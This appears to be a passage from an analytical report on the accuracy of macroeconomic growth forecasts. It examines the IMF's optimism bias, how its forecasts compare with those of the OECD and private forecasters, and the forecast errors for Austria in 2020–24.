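Forecasts lose most of their accuracy between the three-month and 15-month horizons. After about two years, a longer horizon makes little difference, as one would expect if forecasters know almost nothing about a particular year that far in advance. In that case, they can do no better than predict a country's normal growth rate, and they will typically miss by as much as growth varies from year to year.

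Timmermann's comparison of draft and published forecasts supports this. IMF staff show the Executive Board a draft about two months before publication. For advanced economies, revisions in those two months reduced the mean squared error of current-year forecasts by about 20 percent in spring and 30 percent in autumn. For next-year forecasts, the reduction was only about 5 percent.

Forecasts for most countries were more accurate in 2004–17 than in 1990–2003. The median country's RMSE fell by about 0.7 points at the shortest horizon and 0.3 points at the four- and five-year horizons. Some of the improvement reflects calmer times. Forecasts for emerging Europe improved greatly because the earlier period included the collapse in output after the end of the Soviet Union. Only about half of the advanced economies had more accurate forecasts four and five years ahead.

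### The average of past growth as a rival

To allow for differences in volatility, Celasun and colleagues compare the IMF's errors with those of their naive benchmark:

$$U = \frac{\sum_t (A_t - F_t)^2}{\sum_t (A_t - \bar A_t)^2}$$

Here $\bar A_t$ is average past growth as known when the IMF made its forecast. A value below one means that the IMF was more accurate than this average. Unlike the U2 statistic in the Austrian studies, this ratio is computed without taking a square root, so a value of 0.6 means that the IMF's RMSE was about 23 percent lower than that of the average.

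In three-quarters of economies, the ratio was below about 0.4 for the autumn current-year forecasts and below about 0.6 for the spring ones. For the spring next-year forecasts, it was above one in a quarter of economies, which means the average of past growth was the better forecast there. Three to five years ahead, the median ratio was only slightly below one, so the average of past growth was better in close to half of economies.

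Advanced economies did worse on this measure than their low RMSEs suggest. Their median ratio reached one by the spring forecast for the next year, at a horizon of 21 months. Fuel exporters had the largest absolute errors but some of the best ratios, because their growth is so volatile that an average predicts it poorly.

By this ratio, the IMF's advantage over the average has grown since the 1990s for most countries at horizons of up to two years. In most advanced economies it has shrunk, except in current-year forecasts, where it has grown for about half of them. The RMSEs of next-year forecasts for advanced economies therefore probably fell more because growth was steadier than because forecasting improved.

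The IMF Independent Evaluation Office had judged the IMF's medium-term forecasts (three to five years ahead) more favourably, finding them clearly more accurate than naive ones. But it compared them with a mechanical trend and a no-change forecast, which is easier to beat than an average.

### How large the optimism is

In 2004–17 the IMF underpredicted the median country's growth by an average of about 0.1 percentage points for the current year, and its average error for the next year was close to zero. It overpredicted growth by an average of 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.5 points three to five years ahead. In one country in four, its three- to five-year forecasts were too high by more than a point a year.

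These errors add up, so a country with the median error at every horizon would end up with GDP about 1.7 percent below the IMF's projection for the fifth year. This matters most for debt. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, pays a real interest rate of 2 percent and balances its budget before interest. With forecast growth of 2 percent a year, its debt ratio would be projected to stay constant. If GDP actually grows by 1.5 percent a year, the ratio rises by about half a percentage point every year.

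Forecasts made three to five years ahead were too high by a statistically significant margin in more than a quarter of countries, and too low in about 6 percent. In emerging Europe, forecasts were significantly too optimistic for about two-thirds of countries, though these countries were all exposed to the same crises. Forecasts for developing Asia were often too pessimistic. Short-term forecasts were generally good, but low-income countries were the main exception, with a median overprediction of about 0.35 percentage points for the next year.

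The next-year forecasts had been much more optimistic in the 1990s. In Timmermann's sample, the average error was negative in all seven regions. For advanced economies it was −0.55 points in the spring forecasts and −0.36 in the autumn ones, and for Africa about −1.5 in both. The IMF also tended to lower its next-year forecasts between spring and autumn. This was a sign of inefficiency, because predictable downward revisions mean the spring forecasts should have been lower.

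Overprediction in the median emerging or low-income country fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points from one period to the next, at all horizons. Some of the decline was good luck, because nobody had expected the worldwide boom of 2004 to 2007. *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth* (de Resende, 2014), a background paper for the Independent Evaluation Office, shows that even the forecasts made five years earlier were too low for those years, by up to 0.9 points on average across countries.

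The optimism extended beyond poor countries with unreliable data. The Independent Evaluation Office gives average errors in the spring forecasts for the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies from 1990 to 2011, including 2009.

| Country | Current year | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.07 | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Germany | +0.17 | −0.79 | −1.28 | −1.08 |
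| Italy | −0.40 | −1.26 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Japan | −0.03 | −1.20 | −2.27 | −2.05 |
| Mexico | −0.28 | −1.52 | −2.52 | −2.60 |
| India | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.55 | +0.92 |
| China | +1.16 | +1.77 | +1.77 | +1.58 |

One bad year cannot explain errors as large as Italy's. The five-year forecasts cover 17 outcomes, so an average error of −1.62 points adds up to about −27.5 points. Even a miss of 7 points in 2009 would account for only about a quarter of that total. In Italy and Japan, the IMF kept expecting a return to growth rates that their economies no longer reached. In China, it expected growth to be lower than it turned out to be.

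### The decision to leave out 2009

Celasun and colleagues explain that wars, disasters and financial crises cause growth to collapse, while windfalls of similar size, such as a major oil discovery, are rare. Even a good forecaster will therefore overpredict growth on average, so the study leaves out 2009.

They also remove years in which conflict killed at least 100 people per million inhabitants, the years of the Ebola epidemic in three West African countries, and 2015 for Ireland, when multinational companies moved intellectual property there and GDP jumped. But 2009 has by far the largest effect on how lopsided the data are.

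With 2009 included again, forecasts for most of the world are still more accurate than in 1990–2003 at horizons of up to four years. Advanced economies, where the crisis began, are the exception. From the spring next-year forecast onwards, forecasts for the median advanced economy are less accurate than in the earlier period. The decline in optimism for advanced economies also almost disappears, remaining only in current-year and next-year forecasts. The decline is smaller for fuel exporters too, while in the other groups the change in bias is much the same with or without 2009.

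A rough calculation shows how much a single year can affect these measures. If a country has an RMSE of 1.8 points over 13 years, adding an error of −5 points for 2009 raises it to about 2.2. For forecasts five years ahead, de Resende puts the average error for 2009 at −4.2 points. Adding that to 13 years with an average error of −0.5 points brings the average to almost −0.8.

The study excludes 2009 at every forecast horizon. This is reasonable for forecasts made in 2004, but there is little reason to exclude those made in 2009 itself, when the collapse was already visible. Those forecasts could have shown how quickly the IMF recognised the slump.

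It also keeps 2010, when many economies rebounded more strongly than expected. Removing the slump but not the rebound makes the IMF look more cautious than it was. The rule for natural disasters biases the results in the same direction, because it removes a year only if the damage exceeded 3 percent of GDP and growth was negative. Countries that suffered a disaster but kept growing stay in the sample.

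Still, leaving out 2009 strengthens the evidence for medium-term optimism, because the bias remains without the year that would have exaggerated it most. This conflicts with the Independent Evaluation Office's explanation that the optimism came largely from missed recessions. In de Resende's pooled data, the average error five years ahead was −0.3 points, and it disappeared when he excluded the large recessions. Three years ahead, the average error was −0.5 points, and about half of it remained after the same exclusion.

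The difference probably comes from the years after 2011, when de Resende's sample ends. Celasun and colleagues include six more years, and they attribute the increased optimism for advanced economies to the long period of weak growth after the financial crisis and to the euro area's debt crisis. In such a slump, growth can fall short of forecasts year after year without dropping below zero, so removing recessions from the sample does not remove the error.

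It is less clear whether the IMF learned from this. The five-year forecasts for 2010 to 2013 date from 2005 to 2008, and the study's data end in 2017, before the pandemic. That leaves only four years of outcomes, 2014 to 2017, for evaluating five-year forecasts made in 2009 or later.

### How the IMF looks five years ahead

A forecast for next year depends largely on the business cycle, while one for five years ahead depends on potential output, which economists cannot observe even in hindsight. According to the Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF estimated in spring 1998 that US potential output was growing by 2.3 percent that year. It revised that estimate to 4.3 percent in spring 2010 and to 3.5 percent two years later. If the estimate for a past year can change by two points, an error of half a point in a five-year forecast is unsurprising. But uncertainty alone would produce errors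 in both directions, so it does not explain why so many were negative.

The IMF gave its desk economists little help with medium-term forecasts. For short-term forecasts, a committee from several departments agrees on a common view of the world economy. The review found no comparable process for the growth potential of major economies and regions. In its survey, 79 percent of desk economists said they used judgment for medium-term forecasts, 44 percent used statistical methods and 34 percent used structural economic models. Many of the economists gave interviewers the impression that they took less care over these forecasts than over the short-term ones. Yet more than half of the private-sector respondents considered the medium-term forecasts more important for policy discussions.

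Learning from mistakes was also haphazard. Only half of the desk economists said anyone had analysed their country's past forecast errors while they were on the desk. When a new economist took over a desk, how much they learned depended on their predecessor's goodwill. More experienced staff made smaller errors, although the review found that experience of a particular country clearly helped only in low-income countries, where data are scarce and judgment matters more.

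The desks also had reasons to avoid unusual forecasts. Economists told the office that they had to write lengthy justifications when they departed from the private consensus, and that accurate forecasts did little for their performance reviews. Predicting a recession that never came could seem worse than missing one that everybody else missed too. These incentives can explain missed recessions better than they can explain growth forecasts that are half a point too high year after year. A simpler explanation for those forecasts is that forecasters expected growth to return to its earlier trend, and nobody had to check whether the trend had changed.

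### Errors that the IMF could have predicted

The IMF's forecast errors for many countries moved together with its errors for the largest economies. When its autumn forecast for the current year overpredicted euro area growth by one percentage point, it typically overpredicted growth in the median country by half a point. The corresponding figure for an error in the US forecast was 0.13 points. For China it was 0.27 to 0.46 points, depending on the horizon. Errors for China were the most widely shared, with a significant positive link to those for close to 40 percent of economies at the five-year horizon. Errors in forecasting the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, mattered most for fuel exporters.

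The IMF could not have used these links at the time, because it did not yet know its errors. The efficiency tests instead use the IMF's forecasts as predictors. In 10 to 25 percent of economies, growth turned out higher than forecast when the IMF expected strong US growth, which suggests that the desks allowed too little for US growth. For China, the opposite mistake was more common. In almost a third of economies, the IMF tended to overpredict growth when its five-year forecast for China was high.

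Some of these results may be due to chance. In its regressions on the large economies' errors, the study counts a coefficient as significant if it passes a one-sided test at the 10 percent level. By that standard, about 10 percent of countries would show a significant positive effect even if the US forecast had no predictive value, and another 10 percent would show a negative one. If the same threshold applies to the efficiency tests, chance alone would produce the lower end of the range for the United States and much of the result for the terms of trade, where forecasts helped predict growth errors in 10 to 30 percent of economies, counting both directions. As in the OECD's review, one worldwide surprise can also affect the results for dozens of countries.

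The US result is more credible than the others because Timmermann had found the same relationship in data from different years. In 1990–2003, the US forecast was significantly and positively related to current-year forecast errors for 31 percent of advanced economies in the spring forecasts and 24 percent in the autumn forecasts.

Celasun and colleagues also test whether the output gap predicts the errors. The WEO has traditionally assumed that the gap closes within five years. If an economy has spare capacity, this assumption raises its growth forecast, and growth will fall short of the forecast if the gap closes more slowly. In the spring forecasts for the following year, they report a relationship of −0.6 between the gap and the forecast error for advanced economies as a group, and a significant negative relationship for about a third of the individual countries. They conclude that the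 IMF overpredicts growth in economies with spare capacity, and recommend not imposing the assumption that the gap will close.

The coefficient's sign does not obviously support this conclusion. Timmermann, who reports similar results for the earlier period, defines the gap as actual minus potential GDP, so an economy with 2 percent spare capacity has a gap of −2. With a coefficient of −0.6, its predicted error is 1.2 points higher than that of an economy at potential, which means less overprediction. On this definition, the IMF was too optimistic about economies running above potential. The recommendation follows from the regression only if the later study measured spare capacity as positive.

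Some separate evidence supports the recommendation. The average shortfalls of output from potential in France, Germany, Italy and Japan were among the largest in Timmermann's sample, ranging from 1.6 percent in France to 4.2 percent in Japan, and the IMF overpredicted growth in all four countries. But the IMF may have overestimated their potential output, which would explain both the apparent shortfalls and the optimistic forecasts.

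The simplest efficiency test checks whether one year's forecast error helps predict the next year's. In the autumn forecasts, the previous error helped in 15 to 30 percent of countries in most groups, but in a far smaller share of advanced economies. Celasun and colleagues recommend that forecasters react more strongly to recent errors. But they warn against making up for past optimism with pessimism after a deep slump, because the IMF overpredicted growth during the financial crisis and then underpredicted it in the recovery.

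Their most useful proposal, and the easiest to apply, is that the IMF should closely examine any forecast for two to five years ahead that is well above a country's recent average growth. The IMF could go further and combine the two figures. If the forecast and the average are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, the midpoint between them has a mean squared error (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one. If ρ is 0.6, the midpoint's RMSE is about 11 percent lower. The gain would be smaller where the average is clearly less accurate than the forecast, and a country that has just carried out major reforms may deserve a forecast above its past average.

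### Countries that borrow from the IMF

When a country borrows from the IMF, its growth forecast becomes part of the loan programme that its government negotiates with IMF staff. Both sides may have reason to prefer a high forecast, because it makes debt look easier to repay and may encourage other lenders to provide money.

In 2004–17, the WEO forecasts for programme countries were only slightly more optimistic than those for other emerging and low-income countries one and two years ahead, and about as optimistic four and five years ahead. The Independent Evaluation Office looked instead at the forecasts in the documents for 103 programmes in 2002–11, and found that in most programmes the short-term growth forecasts were unbiased or too pessimistic.

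The exceptions were programmes with "exceptional access", in which the IMF lends more than its normal limits. Their growth forecasts were significantly optimistic. They made up less than 15 percent of the programmes but more than 80 percent of the money paid out, so an average over all programmes hides a bias that affected most of the lending.

In the same large programmes, the forecasts for the government's budget balance were too pessimistic, although strong growth should improve the budget. The review suggests that this is because the budget balance is a formal target of the programme, and a cautious forecast makes the target easier to meet. Growth is not a target, and growth below the forecast may give the government a good excuse if it misses the budget target.

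That fits the pattern, but other explanations are possible. Countries need exceptionally large loans in exceptionally severe crises, which forecasters tend to underestimate everywhere. A programme forecast also assumes that the government will carry out the agreed policies, so growth may fall short if it does not. And if the IMF underestimated how much budget cuts reduce growth, as Blanchard and Leigh argue, growth would have fallen short of the forecasts in countries making large cuts even if nobody had made them deliberately optimistic.

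The office compared the initial forecasts for nine programmes, including Argentina's in 2003 and Greece's in 2010, with those of private economists. Neither set was consistently more accurate. Private economists had no programme to defend, so their similar errors suggest that negotiation was not the main problem. However, nine cases are few, and the private economists may have relied on the IMF's figures.

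The IMF usually reduced or reversed its initial optimism at the programme's first review, about three months later, while the private forecasts changed less. This could be because the staff no longer needed a high figure once the board had approved the loan, but it could equally be because they had gained access to better information. We would need to know what the staff actually expected when they signed the programme to tell which explanation is right.

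The IMF's own reviews of finished programmes are little help in judging its forecasts. Of the 42 that the office examined, only one used statistical tests to assess the forecasts, and many just listed the unexpected shocks that had made growth differ from the projections. Six governments criticised how the reviews had interpreted the forecasts. Four said the projections had been too optimistic, and two said they had been too pessimistic.

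### Political influence

Some academic studies have linked biases in programme forecasts to political pressure on the IMF. The Independent Evaluation Office mentions these studies but does not test the claim. Its direct evidence is a survey of 179 central bank and finance ministry officials, a large majority of whom agreed that the WEO forecasts for their country were free of political influence.

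Such answers are weak evidence. A government that had obtained a better forecast would be unlikely to report it, and the office notes that countries may disagree about what influence is appropriate. The officials' views on accuracy are more revealing. Three-quarters thought the WEO's growth forecasts for their country were about right, but 18 percent thought they were consistently too low and only 6 percent consistently too high. In October 2013, India's finance minister publicly objected when the IMF cut its growth forecast for the country from 5.6 to 3.8 percent. If governments do put pressure on the forecasters, it is probably mostly for higher figures.

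The pattern of errors is not clear evidence of political influence, however. Political pressure should be strongest on forecasts for the current year and the next, which attract the most attention and affect the current budget, but outside low-income countries these forecasts showed little bias in 2004–17. Forecasts were most optimistic three to five years ahead, where governments have less to gain from a higher number and the IMF's own checks were weakest. Political influence is most plausible in the large loan programmes, but the published errors alone are not enough to distinguish it from an honest misjudgement of a severe crisis.

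## Which forecaster is better? The IMF, the OECD and private economists compared

The IMF and the OECD have mostly evaluated their forecasts over different years, countries and horizons, so their published errors do not show which is more accurate. A fair comparison needs both institutions' forecasts for the same countries and years, made at about the same time. Even then, the result depends on small differences because the forecasts are so similar.

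### How far apart the forecasts are

Turner compares year-ahead forecasts for the G7 over 1991–2011 from the OECD, the IMF, Consensus Economics and the British research institute that maintains the NiGEM model. Two forecasts for the same country and year typically differed by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. The average error was about four times as large, ranging from 1.1 points for France to 2.1 for Japan. Among 882 pairs of forecasts, the gap exceeded the country's average error only five times, always for the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany in 2009 or 2010. The OECD's review of 2007–12 found that the European Commission's errors were also similar.

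This closeness limits how far one forecaster can beat another. Both forecasts face the same outcome, so the sizes of their errors cannot differ by more than the forecasts themselves:

$$\big|\,|e_1|-|e_2|\,\big| \le |F_1-F_2|$$

Even a forecaster that was closer to the outcome every year would have a mean absolute error only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points below its rival's. In practice, the more accurate forecaster changes from year to year, so the averages differ by much less. Detecting such a small difference takes many observations, and a single country yields only one a year.

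### What pooling countries adds

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data with Applications to OECD and IMF Forecasts* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2022) extends the Diebold–Mariano test to many countries at once. It compares the two institutions' year-ahead growth forecasts for 29 OECD countries over 1998–2016, using 551 pairs of errors.

The test starts with the difference in loss for each country *i* and year *t*, where the loss *L* is either the absolute or the squared error:

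$$d_{i,t} = L(e^{\text{OECD}}_{i,t}) - L(e^{\text{IMF}}_{i,t})$$

A positive value means that the IMF was closer. The next step is to average these differences over the *n* countries in each year, and then over the *T* years:

$$\bar d_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar d_t$$

The last step divides the overall average by its standard error. Akgun and colleagues find no correlation in the loss differences from one year to the next, and in that case their simplest robust statistic is

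$$S = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}} \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar d_t - \bar d)^2$$

This is a Diebold–Mariano test on 19 yearly averages. The 29 countries help only by making those averages steadier, and how much they help depends on how closely the countries move together. If every country's loss difference has variance σ² and any two countries have correlation ρ, the variance of a yearly average is

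$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Using 29 countries reduces the variance to one twenty-ninth if ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.2, the same countries reduce it only as much as about 4.4 independent countries would, and adding more countries could not raise that figure above five.

A shared recession affects the comparison even though both institutions miss it. When growth collapses everywhere, the lower forecast is closer to the outcome, so an institution that had become slightly more pessimistic about the world economy would do better in nearly every country at once. Squaring the errors magnifies this advantage. If two forecasts differ by 0.3 points, their squared errors differ by 0.69 when the errors are 1.0 and 1.3, but by 3.09 when they are 5.0 and 5.3.

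Suppose the two institutions had been equally accurate in every year except 2009, when the OECD's errors were 0.2 points smaller in all 29 countries. A test that treated the 551 differences as independent would give a statistic of −5.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence for the OECD. The test on yearly averages would give −1.0, because the OECD was more accurate in only one year.

Akgun and colleagues used simulations to measure how often the mistake would lead to a false finding. They generated 2,000 samples in which the forecasters were equally accurate but strong common shocks affected all countries. With 30 countries and 20 years, the test that ignores the common shocks found a significant difference in 64 percent of samples, when it should have done so in 5 percent. With 100 countries, the rate rose to 81 percent. The test on yearly averages found a significant difference in about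 7 percent of samples in both cases.

### The IMF against the OECD

The table shows the average loss differences. Positive figures mean that the IMF's forecasts were more accurate. The last row excludes Greece and is derived from the country results that Akgun and colleagues publish.

| Countries | Absolute errors (points) | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | +0.003 | −0.049 |
| G7 | +0.047 | +0.054 |
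| The other 22 | −0.011 | −0.081 |
| The other 21, without Greece | −0.002 | +0.014 |

Overall, the two institutions were about equally accurate. The test statistic is 0.11 with absolute errors (p = 0.92) and −0.21 with squared errors (p = 0.84). The estimate for absolute errors is fairly precise, so that result does not simply reflect a weak test. Its standard error is about 0.03 points, so a true difference of more than about 0.07 points in either direction would be hard to reconcile with the data.

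Ignoring the shared errors would not have changed the conclusion here, as the statistics would have been 0.13 and −0.32. For squared errors, accounting for them changed the statistic from −0.32 to −0.21, which implies that the 29 countries provided about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones.

The IMF had the better record for the G7 and the OECD for the other countries. Akgun and colleagues split the sample this way because an earlier study had found less bias in the IMF's forecasts for larger economies, which it linked to political influence. Neither gap is statistically significant, even in a joint test of both groups. The OECD's lead outside the G7 also depends on Greece, where its average squared error was 2.09 lower than the IMF's. Without Greece, the OECD's lead almost disappears when measured by absolute errors, and the IMF is ahead when measured by squared errors.

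Testing each country separately, Akgun and colleagues find five with a difference that is significant at the 10 percent level.

| Country | More accurate | Difference in MAE (points) | p-value, absolute errors | p-value, squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | IMF | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Belgium | IMF | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Canada | IMF | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| New Zealand | OECD | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
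| Spain | OECD | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With 29 countries, chance alone would produce about three such results. There are five when measured by absolute errors and three by squared errors, so the list is a poor guide to which forecaster to trust for Belgium or Spain next year. For Austria, the IMF's average error was 0.04 points smaller, with a p-value of 0.49.

Finally, Akgun and colleagues used the k-means algorithm to sort the countries into two groups. Measured by absolute errors, the IMF was 0.06 points better in a group of 19 countries and the OECD 0.11 points better in the other ten. The test firmly rejects equal accuracy, but this result is unconvincing because the algorithm formed the groups from the same loss differences that the test then examined. Every country where the OECD led by more than 0.03 points went into one group and the rest into the other. Sorting coin tosses into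 heads and tails would also produce two significantly different groups. A convincing test would form the groups using data up to 2007, for example, and compare accuracy in later years.

The strongest common pattern over time in the absolute errors swings sharply between 2008 and 2010. In 13 countries, including Austria, Spain and Greece, it implies smaller errors for the OECD in 2008 and for the IMF in the recovery. The signs for the other 16 imply the reverse, so neither institution forecast the crisis better in every country.

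The study measures each institution's errors against outcomes from that institution's own publications. This is reasonable if the two define growth differently, but a revision that appears in one database and not yet in the other then counts as a difference in forecasting skill. With gaps of a few hundredths of a point, that could determine which institution appears more accurate.

### What a few weeks of data are worth

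Akgun and colleagues say that they compare OECD forecasts published in June with IMF forecasts published in July, close enough to be comparable. However, the IMF's July update omits Austria, which is in the sample. If the study used the IMF's April figures instead, as seems likely, the OECD had at least a month's more data, and the IMF was still as accurate.

The handicap is small at this horizon. Timmermann estimates that two more months of data cut the mean squared error of such forecasts by only about 5 percent, which would reduce a typical error of 1.5 points by about 0.04 points. But the IMF's lead in the G7 is hardly larger, at 0.047 points.

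Celasun and colleagues show that the ranking can depend on the timing of the forecasts. They compare the WEO with the monthly Consensus forecast. When they pair the spring WEO with the March Consensus and the autumn WEO with the September one, the WEO has the lower RMSE in 56 to 66 percent of countries, both for the current year and in the autumn forecasts for the next year. When they use the April and October Consensus instead, the private economists are more accurate in most cases.

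Neither pairing is quite fair. The WEO normally appears in April and October, so the first pairing gives the IMF a few weeks' advantage. The second tends to favour the private economists, because the IMF's forecasts take several weeks to prepare and the WEO comes out before the Consensus in some years and after it in others. The IMF is ahead in one comparison and behind in the other, as one would expect if the two were about equally good with the same information. Celasun and colleagues conclude much the same. In the first pairing, the difference is significant in Diebold–Mariano tests for only about as many countries as one would expect by chance.

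In the spring forecasts for the following year, however, the WEO was more accurate in only about 40 percent of countries, even against the earlier Consensus. Timing cannot explain this result, since it favoured the IMF. Celasun and colleagues also note that the Consensus seems to do better for some major economies, and suggest that the IMF find out why.

The Consensus is an average, and the mean squared error of an average can never exceed the average mean squared error of the forecasts in it. The IMF matched the Consensus, so it probably did better than a typical bank or research house.

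For someone who needs a forecast today, the newest one is usually the best choice, whoever made it. Comparing the forecasters' skill is harder, because an evaluator has to allow for when each forecast was made, as Fortin and colleagues did for Austria.

### Does one forecaster know something the others do not?

Two equally accurate forecasters could still hold different information. The comparisons of average losses by Akgun and colleagues and by Celasun and colleagues cannot detect such differences. An encompassing test could detect them between the IMF and the OECD, like the test for WIFO and the IHS.

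*How do the OECD Growth Projections for the G7 Economies Perform?* uses regressions to test whether OECD and Consensus forecasts for 1991–2006 added information to naive forecasts. Both did so in the spring for the current year and in the autumn for the next. Because the OECD and the private economists were informative at the same horizons, the results give no sign that either had information the other lacked.

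There is also little to gain from averaging forecasts that are so similar. For any two errors,

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(F_1-F_2)^2}{4}$$

If both forecasters' errors are about 1.5 points and their forecasts differ by 0.4 points, averaging the two lowers the RMSE by only about 1 percent. A regression could find better weights than one half each, but 19 or 20 years of data are too few to estimate those weights well.

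### Why they agree

Turner calls it disconcerting that different forecasters' year-ahead errors are so similar, both on average and in individual years. One possible reason is herding. Forecasters watch each other, and Turner quotes the economist John Kay's observation that "it is always safer to be wrong in a crowd". The IMF's desk economists described similar incentives.

Yet similar errors are weak evidence of herding. Imagine forecasters who never see each other's work. Each starts from the best available forecast and adds an independent misjudgement with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Events that nobody could foresee then move growth by a further 1.5 points, again measured by the standard deviation. The correlation between two forecasters' errors would be

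$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.96$$

Their forecasts would differ by 0.34 points on average and miss by 1.2 points, close to Turner's figures for the G7. The shocks alone can account for most of the similarity.

Shared data and methods could explain much of the similarity between the forecasts. The institutions use the same national accounts and surveys, and Turner describes the IMF, the Commission and the OECD as forecasting in much the same way. Forecasters also tend to assume that growth will soon return to its long-run trend, so if they agree on the trend, they will agree on most year-ahead forecasts.

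Turner checks whether forecasts that rely more on models differ from the rest. British forecasts from rival models in the 1980s were further apart, which suggests that different methods can produce different views. But the British institute's G7 forecasts, which come from NiGEM, had much the same errors as the other forecasts. Turner argues that this is because such models also tend to return growth to its average. The OECD has also used NiGEM since about 2010, so its forecasts and the institute's were not fully independent in the last years of the comparison.

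Whatever the cause, agreement among forecasters is a poor guide to how wrong they may be. A finance ministry that finds the IMF, OECD and Consensus forecasts within 0.3 percentage points of each other should still expect a typical year-ahead error of more than one point.

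## Austria, 2020–24: pandemic, energy shock and a long recession

Austrian growth was unusually hard to forecast after 2019. The pandemic caused the largest errors, but the errors for 2024 had more political effect because the chancellor blamed them for a budget shortfall. Scheiblecker, an economist at WIFO, tracks the forecasts of WIFO, the IHS, the OeNB, the European Commission, the OECD and the IMF for each year from 2020 to 2024, starting with those made in December two years earlier.

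### Collapse, rebound and an energy shock

Until December 2019, the six institutions expected growth of about 1.5 percent in 2020. Forecasts made in March 2020 were for a fall of just over 2 percent, and those made in June were for a fall of 5.5 to 7.5 percent. By September the range was 6.75 to 8 percent, and the first full annual accounts showed a fall of 6.8 percent. All the forecasts from before the pandemic were therefore more than 8 percentage points too high.

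The errors for 2021 have the opposite sign. GDP grew by 4.7 percent, while the December 2019 forecasts were again about 1.5 percent, at least 3 points too low. The forecasters underpredicted growth only because they had not foreseen the slump from which Austria was recovering. They had expected GDP in 2021 to be about 3 percent above its 2019 level, but it was about 2.4 percent below.

Most institutions expected growth of around 4.5 percent for 2022. They lowered their forecasts after Russia invaded Ukraine in February, then raised them again as good data came in, and their final forecasts were close to the outcome. The damage from higher energy prices came a year later. GDP shrank in 2023, although in December 2021 the institutions had expected growth of 2 to 2.5 percent for that year. WIFO cut its forecast faster than the others and reached −0.8 percent in September 2023, while the IMF's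 last forecast for the year was still about one percentage point too high.

Scheiblecker gives growth in 2023 as −0.8 percent, the figure Statistics Austria published in autumn 2024. However, WIFO's October 2024 forecast lists −1.0 percent for that year, according to a table in *Aktuelle Themen zur Budgetentwicklung 2024 und 2025* (2024), a report by the Budgetdienst, parliament's budget office. WIFO's earlier forecast for 2023 was close to both figures and matched one of them exactly.

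### Two years of cuts for 2024

By 2024 the pandemic was over and inflation was falling. No new external shock hit the economy. Even so, the six institutions lowered their forecasts for 2024 by 1.75 to 2.75 percentage points between December 2022 and December 2024, in steps Scheiblecker describes as hesitant and gradual.

Forecasters had not expected the recession in industry to last so long or consumers to remain so cautious. Business surveys were also misleading. Around the turn of 2023–24, both the European Commission's sentiment indicator and the purchasing managers' index pointed to an improvement, then fell again. Forecasters who relied on these surveys had reason to delay the predicted recovery by a few months each time rather than drop it from their forecasts.

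Consumers also surprised forecasters. Real wages rose in 2024, but the Budgetdienst reports that households increased their saving from 8.7 to 11.4 percent of income. In October 2024 WIFO expected private consumption to grow by only 0.1 percent that year and investment to fall by 2.8 percent. In later data, investment accounts for more of the weakness. The economics ministry's comparison of forecasts, *Prognosevergleich für Österreich* (BMWET, 2026), shows that consumption grew by 1.0 percent in 2024 and investment fell by 4.3 percent.

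Two years of cuts suggest that the forecasts were inefficient, with forecasters accounting for only part of the bad news in each round. One year is not enough to prove this, because bad news may have kept coming.

### One forecast, two errors

The forecast error for 2024 depends heavily on the data vintage. In autumn 2023 WIFO forecast growth of 1.2 percent for 2024. *Konjunkturprognosen in unsicheren Zeiten*, by Ertl, Six and Solder, reports that Statistics Austria first estimated growth at −1.2 percent and later revised this to −0.7 percent. The table adds WIFO's last two forecasts for the year. The December one comes from *Verhaltene Wachstumsaussichten* (2024), a summary by the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO).

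| WIFO forecast made in | Forecast for 2024 (percent) | Error with first figure (points) | Error with revised figure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | +1.2 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| October 2024 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| December 2024 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

The autumn 2023 forecast was poor against both the first and the revised growth figures. WIFO's average error at that horizon was about one percentage point in 1995–2017, and this error was roughly twice that or more. The accuracy of the later forecasts depends on which figure is used. Against the first figure, WIFO's forecast improved between October and December 2024, though it was still too optimistic. Against the revised figure, the October forecast was almost perfect and the December one was slightly too pessimistic.

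The revision also changes whether growth rose or fell in 2024. In the figures available in spring 2025, the recession deepened, from −1.0 percent in 2023 to −1.2 percent in 2024. In the June 2026 data, it eased slightly, from −0.8 to −0.7 percent. A forecast of any improvement in 2024 would therefore have been wrong about the direction on the earlier data but right on the revised data.

Scheiblecker's study appeared in July 2025, before the full accounts for 2024 existed, so the forecast errors it reports for that year are based on the quarterly accounts of June 2025.

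### Was WIFO really the most accurate?

Scheiblecker's averages cover the forecasts for 2021–24. The table gives them in percentage points, with each institution's largest error for two of the years.

| Forecaster | Number of forecasts | MAE | RMSE | Largest error, 2022 | Largest error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIFO | 35 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| IHS | 35 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| OeNB | 22 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
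| European Commission | 33 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| OECD | 20 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| IMF | 20 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

In WIFO's summary of the study, Scheiblecker says that WIFO "performed best". WIFO had the lowest MAE, but it published the comparison itself, and its lead over the IHS and the OeNB is only 0.1 points. Because the figures are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 0.2 points. WIFO and the IHS are level on RMSE.

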